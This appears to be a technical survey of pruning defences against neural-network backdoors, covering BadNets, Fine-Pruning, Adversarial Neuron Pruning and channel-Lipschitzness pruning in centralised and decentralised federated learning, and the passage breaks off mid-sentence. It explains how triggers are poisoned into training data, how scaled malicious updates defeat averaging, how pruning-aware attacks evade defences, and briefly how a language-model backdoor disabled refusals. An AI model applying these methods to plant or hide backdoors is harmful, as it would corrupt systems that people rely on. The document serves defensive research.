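# Pruning as a defence against backdoors in neural networks, and why it is hard to use in decentralised federated learning

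## Backdoors, pruning and training by many parties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. One way to remove a backdoor after training is pruning, which means permanently setting some of the network's neurons or weights to zero. If a few parts of the network carry the hidden behaviour, deleting them should remove it. This is fairly simple when one person holds the whole network and some trustworthy data to test it on. It is harder when many parties train the network together, especially when none of them is in charge.

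### Neurons, weights and triggers

A network that classifies images is a stack of layers. Layer $i$ takes the list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ holds the layer's weights, $b_i$ holds constants called biases, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers match the labels on the training images. Each number in $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of one neuron.

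Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights (a filter) slides across the whole picture. The outputs from all its positions form a channel. Strictly speaking, each position is a separate neuron, but they all share one filter, so work on pruning tends to count the channel as a single neuron. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) does this and takes the sum of the channel's outputs as the neuron's activation. From here on, "neuron" has this meaning.

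In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration of a backdoor. They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary convolutional network that classified them with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened that pixel in the copies, relabelled the copies with the answer they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together, without changing its architecture.

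In one version of the attack, Gu and colleagues trained networks to label triggered images of one digit as another digit, and tried all 90 such pairs. The backdoored networks' error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some cases slightly lower. They gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images. Testing such a network on held-out images will not reveal the backdoor, because those images contain no triggers.

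The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network misclassified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, they also found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, which is much of the reason to hope that pruning can remove backdoors.

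A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the photographed object rather than a mark added to the image. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained networks to classify green cars or cars with racing stripes as birds.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works and what it costs:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

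$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly}}{\text{all ordinary inputs}}$$

Attack success rate and clean accuracy can each mislead when reported alone. A network that answers "bird" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but it is useless because its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. A pruning method that damages a network until it guesses at random lowers the attack success rate to about 10%, but clean accuracy also falls to 10%. A failed attack does not always score zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report a score of 10% for an attack that failed completely, because a tenth of their test images really were birds.

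### Pruning

Engineers first pruned networks to make them smaller. The idea goes back at least to *Optimal Brain Surgeon and General Network Pruning* (1993), which *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) cites as a forerunner. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Pool and colleagues, 2015) describes a version with three steps: train the network normally, remove every connection whose weight is below a threshold, then retrain what is left. Retraining is essential because accuracy suffers badly without it.

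A defender can prune single weights, as they did, or whole neurons. The choice is recorded in a mask, a list with a zero for each part to remove and a one for each part to keep, and multiplying the network by the mask carries out the pruning. In the MNIST network from *BadNets*, the second convolutional layer has 32 channels, and each channel's filter has 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 weights. A mask over neurons has 32 entries for that layer, while a mask over weights has 12,800. Removing a neuron removes everything its 400 weights do, whether useful or harmful. A mask over weights can be more selective, but the defender has to make 12,800 decisions correctly.

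Defenders use pruning to try to remove the parts of a network that matter most to the backdoor, usually without knowing what the trigger is, whereas compression removes the parts that matter least to the network. An early and influential method, Fine-Pruning, removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Retraining after pruning, here called fine-tuning, restores lost accuracy and may also overwrite whatever remains of the backdoor.

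### Training with a server

Federated learning lets many participants train one network without pooling their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, whose photos and typed messages are good training data but often too private to upload. The participants are called clients, and a central server coordinates them.

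One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes as follows. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several steps or passes, and arrives at its own version $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends this version back and keeps its data. The server then averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

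$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold between them.

Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one weight in the network starts the round at 0.50. Local training moves it to 0.80 on the first client, 0.40 on the second and 0.60 on the third. The server computes 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56, and does the same for every other weight.

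The server has to rely on the clients' own reports of how much data they have. If the first client claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, the average rises to 0.776. Research on backdoors often gives every client equal weight for this reason, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Equal weights would give 0.60 in the example.

Clients seldom hold similar data. Data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when their distribution differs between participants, for example in which classes each one holds. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST. They sorted the 60,000 training images by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had only two digits. With one choice of training settings, a convolutional network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy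 when the images were shuffled before the split, and 229 rounds when they were sorted.

Later experiments mostly use a less extreme split. For each class, the experimenter draws the clients' shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Lower values of its parameter make the shares more uneven, and 0.5 is a common choice. Uneven data slow training and also help attackers. Because honest clients' models already differ a good deal from one another, a malicious one can pass as merely unusual, as Wu and colleagues note.

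Averaging does offer some protection of its own. If a client simply trains on triggered images and submits the result, its model is one among many and the average cancels most of its effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a crude way round this, which was to multiply the malicious update before sending it. Late in training the honest clients' updates roughly cancel out. An attacker who wants the server's model $G$ to turn into a backdoored model $X$ can therefore submit

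$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) + G$$

where $n$ is now the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the model. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, an attacker who wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.20 = 20.5. The server divides the change of 20 by 100 and lands on 0.70.

In the image experiments, one attacker taking part in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor gradually faded over later rounds.

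A value of 20.5 is easy to notice among weights near 0.5. The usual defence is to cap the size of every update, which *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) treats as a normal part of federated averaging. With a cap of 0.5 on the change, the same attack would shift the weight by only 0.005. Simple scaling attacks are now mostly obsolete, but they still appear in benchmarks alongside newer attacks that try to make a malicious update look ordinary.

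### Training without a server

*A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons for removing the central server, including that it can crash, it has to handle traffic from every client, and everyone must trust it. In decentralised federated learning, the participants are nodes in a graph. Nodes joined by a link are called neighbours and can exchange models directly. Most designs keep the number of links small, because if every node sends messages to every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes.

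In each round a node trains on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours, and mixes what it receives into its own model. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, a benchmark for backdoors in this setting, write the mixing step for node $i$ as

$$w_{i,t+1} = \alpha\, w_{i,t+\frac12} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\big(\{w_{j,t+\frac12} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}\big)$$

The subscript $t+\frac12$ marks a model after local training and before mixing, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours. AGG is a rule for combining the neighbours' models, in the simplest case a plain average. $\alpha$ sets how much of its own model a node keeps, and is 0.5 by default.

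In a ring of four nodes, A, B, C and D, one weight might be 0.80, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20 respectively after local training. A's neighbours are B and D, whose average is 0.30, so A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. B's weight also becomes 0.55, while C's and D's become 0.45. Mixing again without further training would give 0.525, 0.525, 0.475 and 0.475. The weights approach the overall average of 0.50, although no node computes it.

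An older way to write this puts all the mixing proportions into one table $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the influence of node $j$ on node $i$. Each row adds up to 1, and entries are zero where there is no link. A's row in the ring is ½, ¼, 0, ¼. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this form to study speed. With this setup, the busiest machine in a large cluster has to communicate only with its neighbours. Averaging on a server is the special case in which every node is linked to every other and all entries of $W$ are equal (*DICE*, 2025).

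Without a server, there is also no single model. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, note that the nodes' models can converge over time, but at any given moment twenty nodes have twenty different models. To measure a backdoor across these models, Bouchiha and colleagues report the average and lowest clean accuracy among the honest nodes, and the highest attack success rate at any of them. An average alone could hide a few badly infected nodes, and a poisoned model can spread along the links to nodes that never had contact with the attacker.

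The word "decentralised" causes confusion because some papers use it for training that depends on a server. McMahan and colleagues call their server-based method a "decentralized approach" because the data stay on the phones. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes ordinary federated learning as training "in a decentralized way". *PeerFL* (2024), which presents a simulator for training without a server, credits McMahan and colleagues with introducing an algorithm in which peers average their models among themselves, but the paper by McMahan and colleagues describes averaging on a server.

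Avent and colleagues define federated learning as having a server and call learning without one "fully decentralized". From here on, "decentralised" means that there is no server, and "federated learning" without that adjective means that there is one. Participants are called clients if a server coordinates them and nodes otherwise. The distinction matters in practice because a defence that works on "decentralised data" may still need a server to run it.

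### Who the defender is

How much pruning can do depends heavily on who does it. In *BadNets* the defender is a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a finished one. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the weights, and accepts them if the network does well enough on a private set of test images. The customer knows nothing about how the training went, but has close to ideal conditions for pruning, with a single finished network, the freedom to inspect and change any part of it, and clean data on which to observe its neurons.

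A server in federated learning has the global model and may also see each client's update, but it lacks the clients' training data. Dao and colleagues assume that their server has no clean examples, since collecting them would go against the purpose of federated learning. The clients do have data, so the server can ask them which neurons are active, but some of them may be the attackers. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update.

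A node in decentralised federated learning has access only to its own data, its own model and whatever its neighbours send. In the setting that Bouchiha and colleagues study, it has no information about which or how many participants are malicious, or about the rest of the graph. An honest node's data are clean but may cover only a few of the classes. A node can prune only its own model, and at the default setting of $\alpha$, half of that model comes from its neighbours again in the next round.

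## Pruning neurons that stay silent on clean data

A customer who receives a trained network usually has no images containing the backdoor trigger, but can record which neurons respond to clean images. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence by removing the neurons that stay silent on clean images, on the theory that those neurons carry the backdoor.

### Why silent neurons are suspects

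For a single input, Liu and colleagues call a neuron active if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is exactly zero. Exact zeros are common because their networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. To judge a neuron over a set of $N$ clean inputs, the defender computes its average activation

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_k(x_n)$$

where $a_k(x_n)$ is the output of neuron $k$ on input $x_n$. From here on, a dormant neuron is one whose average activation over clean inputs is low. "Low" has no fixed cutoff, since the defence only needs to know the order of the neurons within a layer.

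The argument for deleting dormant neurons starts from the observation that a network can learn a backdoor with almost no loss of performance on its original task, even though the attacker does not change its architecture. The network must therefore have had spare capacity.

The next premise is that this spare capacity consists of neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. This is an observation and doesn't follow from the first premise. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons contributed to the backdoor, they multiplied the weights feeding them by a constant, then retrained the network's later layers on clean photographs of Swedish traffic signs. Without the multiplication, the Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. With a factor of 20, the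 figures were 68.3% and 45.1%. Amplifying the neurons strengthened the backdoor, so they must have carried at least part of it. Liu and colleagues found similar backdoor neurons in networks for recognising faces and speech.

The last premise is that pruning dormant neurons removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. The small loss of accuracy follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since pruning a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input changes nothing later in the network for those inputs. It is much less certain that pruning removes the backdoor, because that requires the backdoor to depend on dormant neurons.

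### The pruning defence

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean validation images that the attacker has never had, and record each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Sort the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Prune them one at a time in that order, and measure accuracy on the validation images after each removal.
4. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

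Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there affects the network's behaviour more. The procedure takes little compute because it involves no training. It requires only running the network on some clean data, so clients in federated learning can rank neurons the same way using their own images.

Here is a toy example with six neurons and invented numbers. The network starts with 95% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate, and the defender is willing to lose four percentage points of accuracy.

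| Neuron, in pruning order | Average activation, clean inputs | Average activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy after removal | Attack success rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% | 99% |
| B | 0.02 | 3.10 | 95.0% | 58% |
| C | 0.05 | 2.40 | 94.7% | 4% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 92.6% | 4% |
| E | 1.10 | 1.00 | 83.0% | 3% |
| F | 1.90 | 1.80 | not pruned | not pruned |

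Removing A changes nothing, because no input activates it. Removing B and C destroys the backdoor and barely reduces accuracy. D and E help process clean inputs, and removing E takes accuracy below the limit, so the defender restores E and stops. Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in real networks: pruning first removed neurons that nothing activates, then neurons that only the trigger activates, then neurons needed for clean inputs.

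The defender in the example can't see the third and fifth columns, because measuring them requires the trigger. The backdoor was gone once C was pruned, but the defender couldn't tell and lost another two points of accuracy by pruning D. With a different network, the same rule could stop pruning too early, because clean accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether the backdoor remains.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoors from earlier papers.

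The face network recognised 1,283 people from video stills, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. It identified anyone wearing them as one chosen person. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.8%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

The speech network recognised spoken digits. A noise pattern added to the recording made the network output the next digit up, so that a spoken 3 became a 4. The attacker had added 300 such recordings to 3,000 clean ones. The network was 99% accurate on clean recordings, but the attack worked only 77% of the time.

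The third attack was the traffic-sign attack from *BadNets*, and the network classified 85% of clean signs correctly. This version was untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counted as a success. The attack success rate is therefore defined differently here, as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. It was 99.2%, which implies that the network classified fewer than one in a hundred triggered signs correctly.

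In all three networks, the attack success rate fell sharply once the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy stayed close to where it began. In the speech network, whose layer has 256 neurons, that range is about 174 to 210 neurons. When the defender stopped pruning after clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, the success rate was 0% for the face attack, 13% for the speech attack and 35% for the traffic-sign attack.

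### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues also pointed out that a backdoor need not depend on dormant neurons. An attacker who controls training and expects the defender to prune can make the network use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs. The dormant neurons then serve as decoys. The defender still prunes them first, which leaves the backdoor intact.

This can happen in the toy network if neuron E averages 1.1 on clean inputs and 5.0 on triggered ones, and the later layers produce the attacker's answer when E is near 5. The clean averages are the same as before, so the pruning order is too. The defender removes A to D and stops at E, which leaves the backdoor in place. Since a ReLU output can be any number from zero up, a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires instead of which neurons fire. It could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs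 activate.

Liu and colleagues built this pruning-aware attack for all three networks. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant for both clean and triggered inputs. Clean accuracy matched that of the earlier attack. The only drawback for the attacker was in the traffic-sign network, where the success rate before any defence was 90% instead of 99%.

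Pruning alone did badly against this attack. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor weakened. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% previously. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate stayed high while accuracy fell.

### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Their reply was to prune first and then fine-tune the remaining network on clean data, a combination they called fine-pruning. It makes sense to ask why fine-tuning wouldn't be enough by itself. The answer lies in how training changes weights. For a neuron with input weights $w_k$ and a sum $z_k = w_k a_{i-1} + b_k$ before ReLU, the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

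$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k}\,\phi'(z_k)\,a_{i-1}$$

The slope $\phi'(z_k)$ is zero wherever $z_k$ is negative. If the neuron is silent on every clean image, the gradient for its incoming weights is always zero on clean data, so ordinary gradient descent leaves them as the attacker set them. The weights that carry its output to the next layer don't change either, because their gradient is proportional to that output.

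So pruning misses backdoors in active neurons, and fine-tuning misses backdoors in dormant ones. An attacker who hides the backdoor from one exposes it to the other. These are the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues measured:

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
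| Speech, original attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In the traffic-sign networks, clean accuracy rose, from 84.9% to 87.3% under the original attack. Fine-pruning was also much faster than training from scratch. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the architecture of the speech network, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

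The first row of the table doesn't fit the explanation well. If the original face backdoor had depended on neurons that clean images never activate, fine-tuning should have left it intact, but fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely. Presumably some of those neurons responded weakly to clean faces, since dormancy is a matter of degree in practice, or changes elsewhere in the network were enough to break the backdoor.

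Liu and colleagues also modelled the attacker and defender as players in a game, where the defender's score is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. In speech recognition, fine-tuning alone scores 0.555 against the original attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning scores 0.968 and 0.986, so it is the better defence against both attacks. In face recognition, the two defences score almost the same.

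Neither attacker in the game, however, planned for fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, since in the limit fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, but they didn't know how much would be needed. They also tested only convolutional networks with ReLU.

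### How fine-pruning scores now

Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still widely use the method as a baseline. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning was the third most popular baseline. They also found that more than 73% of defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and that most evaluations used simple, visible triggers. A defence can therefore have a good average in this literature mainly because the attacks were simple.

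Fine-pruning's results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the attack. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) count a backdoor as removed when its attack success rate is at most 5%. Fine-pruning removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 of their runs. They also tested it against four other attacks (Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool), alongside plain fine-tuning and a third defence that also fine-tunes. The three defences succeeded in 1 of 69 cases in total, so fine-pruning succeeded at most once. Blended dates from 2017 and mixes a faint picture into the whole photograph, so the failures against it can't be explained by the attack being new or sophisticated.

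All four of these triggers spread over the whole image, but so does WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and the same three defences removed WaNet in 21 of 24 cases. The spread therefore can't fully explain why the four triggers are harder to remove.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, report better results. They tested fine-pruning against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware (which generates a different trigger for each image) on three image collections. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, fine-pruning got the attack success rate below 10% in all nine combinations. Plain fine-tuning never did this against Input-Aware. However, they tried several pruning settings, discarded those that left the attack success rate above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the rest. A real defender can't make this selection without the trigger. Their result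 shows that a suitable amount of pruning exists for these attacks, but not that a defender would find it.

Song and colleagues also found that fine-pruning can reduce accuracy on individual classes without a similar drop in overall accuracy, which is the only figure the 2018 stopping rule uses. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fine-pruning a BadNets network lowered overall accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, but the worst-hit class lost 16 points. In the Input-Aware network, overall accuracy rose by 5.17 points, but one class lost 9.67.

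The broadest recent test is in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), which covers eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three levels of poisoning. The median attack success rate after fine-pruning was 29.5% when the defender had two clean images per class, 6.0% with ten and 12.4% with a hundred. Fine-pruning was therefore not reliable, but five newer pruning methods, which choose neurons or weights by other scores, left higher medians at all three data levels. The only pruning method that did better was the paper's own, with medians of 4.2% to 5.6%. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) reached a roughly similar conclusion in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They ran 122,236 experiments on sixteen defences and concluded that most newer ones were not substantially better than two seminal ones.

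The accuracy lost to fine-pruning also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to networks that had no backdoor, so that any loss of accuracy came from the defence itself. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A participant with few images can therefore expect to lose more accuracy, even if the network never had a backdoor.

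An attacker can do better against fine-pruning by poisoning fewer training images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorBench* that as the share of poisoned images grew, the attack success rate after fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply. They examined the cause using fine-tuning alone and one attack. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10% poisoning, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the network much more.

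Fine-pruning has a worse record outside image classification. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of fine-pruning on networks that locate objects in photographs. For three of the detectors, the attack success rate fell below half only after the defender had pruned more than 50%, 60% or 70% of the neurons, and by then the detectors also performed much worse on clean images. Against one type of attack, more pruning raised the attack success rate. *CatBack* (2025) reports pruning up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of networks that classify rows of data tables. In one architecture, fine-pruning removed the backdoor on smaller two-class problems but failed on a large dataset and on one with many classes.

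For language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) tests the broader idea that a backdoor occupies a small, separable part of the network. Its pruning methods remove whole components, small weights or random weights, and do not select for neurons that stay silent on clean data. A backdoor that switched off the model's refusals degraded faster than its general abilities when whole components were removed, but a backdoor that changed the sentiment of its answers persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model got worse.

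The most direct test of dormancy comes from spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) uses a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters training inputs but leaves their labels correct. It pruned neurons in order of their firing rate on clean data and stopped when accuracy had fallen by four percentage points, a limit similar to the one used in 2018. The attack success rate didn't change in three cases. The largest drop in the others was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it may well have been chance. *Temporal Poisoning* explains this by arguing that the network has to learn a clean-label trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. On this account, an attack that made no attempt to evade pruning produced the same overlap that Liu and colleagues had to engineer. *Temporal Poisoning* didn't test fine-tuning, but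 expects that it would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. That is far from certain, since fine-tuning did remove the face backdoor in 2018 when the backdoor shared its neurons with clean inputs.

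## Other ways to find the neurons that carry a backdoor

Liu and colleagues looked for backdoors in neurons that stay silent on clean images, and later methods look for other signs. All of them try to estimate something that only a person with the trigger can measure directly, which is how much each neuron reacts to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this the trigger-activated change. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, it is the average

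$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x_n) - F_k^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_n)\big\rVert_2$$

where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's output for image $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the trigger added.

A neuron can react strongly to the trigger without contributing to the backdoor, because later layers may ignore it. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, gives a stricter definition. A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if removing it lowers the network's loss on triggered images, measured against the true labels, by more than a set threshold. If two neurons carry the same backdoor and either is enough, removing one changes the loss little, so this definition would miss both.

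A defender can't compute either quantity without the trigger, so each method below uses a score that the defender can compute instead. A method works only as well as its score matches the quantity it replaces.

### Neurons that do damage when disturbed

Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for neurons that cause many errors after a small change to their weights. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply the weights of each neuron by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$. Neither change may exceed a budget $\varepsilon$. They then search for the changes that most increase the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean images:

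$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's factor.

Wu and Wang tried this on three copies of ResNet-18, a common image network with 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an Input-Aware backdoor. With the same budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. In most of those errors, they predicted the attacker's target class, even though none of the images contained a trigger.

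For example, suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 1.0 from a clean image and has a bias of −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.72. The output becomes 0.68, and the later layers respond as they would to a trigger.

To decide what to prune, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solve

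$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w, b) + (1-\lambda)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance, which favours low mask values for neurons that are easy to exploit. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two and is 0.2 by default. The algorithm alternates between them:

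1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random disturbances, and move them one step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Move the mask values one step in the direction that lowers the combined loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 iterations in total, then remove every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's output using averages recorded during training. This would cancel some of the disturbances, so in those networks the method disturbs the normalisation's own scale and shift parameters.

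Because the method learns only one number per neuron, it needs few images. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set), it reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, without any fine-tuning. Fine-pruning with the same images left the Blended attack with a 65% success rate.

The disturbances are essential. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks without them, no mask value came close to zero and the backdoor survived. The strength of the search also matters, and its effect depends on the budget. Against the Blended attack with a budget of 0.1, one search step per iteration left an attack success rate of 65%, while ten steps left 0.9%. With a budget of 0.4, one step left 0.5% and ten steps left 31%, because a strong search with a large budget makes too many neurons look suspicious.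 Wu and Wang consider the method insensitive to its settings, since a wide range of budgets worked in their default configuration. But a defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the failure, since it was slightly higher in the 31% case than in the 0.5% case.

The right budget also depends on the network. Wu and Wang had to halve it for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a budget of 0.012 when it applies the method to the adapter of a model that handles both images and text.

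### Neurons with unusually large weights

Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs no images. Zheng and colleagues note that a trigger is usually a small change to an image that produces a large change in the network's output, so some neurons must be able to turn small changes into large ones. The weights alone determine an upper limit on how much each neuron can amplify a change.

To derive the limit, take two images $x$ and $x'$ and follow the distance between them through the network. The first layer computes $W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$. The bias is the same for both images and cancels out of the difference, so the distance grows by at most a factor $\sigma(W^{(1)})$, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases a distance. The same reasoning applies to each layer up to $l-1$, after which neuron $k$ applies its own weights $w_k^{(l)}$. This gives

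$$\big|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(x')\big| \;\le\; \big\lVert w_k^{(l)}\big\rVert_2\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)\ \lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

If $x'$ is the triggered version of $x$, the left side is the neuron's reaction to the trigger. The product over earlier layers is the same for every neuron in layer $l$, so it doesn't affect their order, and the defender only has to compare the neurons' own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues merge the batch normalisation into the filter, reshape the result into a matrix $W_k$, and use its stretching factor $\sigma(W_k)$ as the score. They prune neuron $k$ if

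$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The whole calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. However, the best value of $u$ varied with the architecture and was about 9 for the VGG-16 network.

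A high limit means a neuron could react strongly to a small trigger, but it may just as well react to ordinary features. The score also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its score ten times higher without changing any of the network's outputs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning doesn't have this problem, because its disturbances are proportional to the weights.

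### Neurons with unusual statistics

In their paper on pre-activations, Zheng and colleagues look at each neuron's values before ReLU. For a typical neuron, these values roughly follow a bell curve, and adding the trigger hardly moves it. For a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered images form two separate bell curves. If a share $\rho$ of the training images contains the trigger, the values over the whole training set follow the mixture

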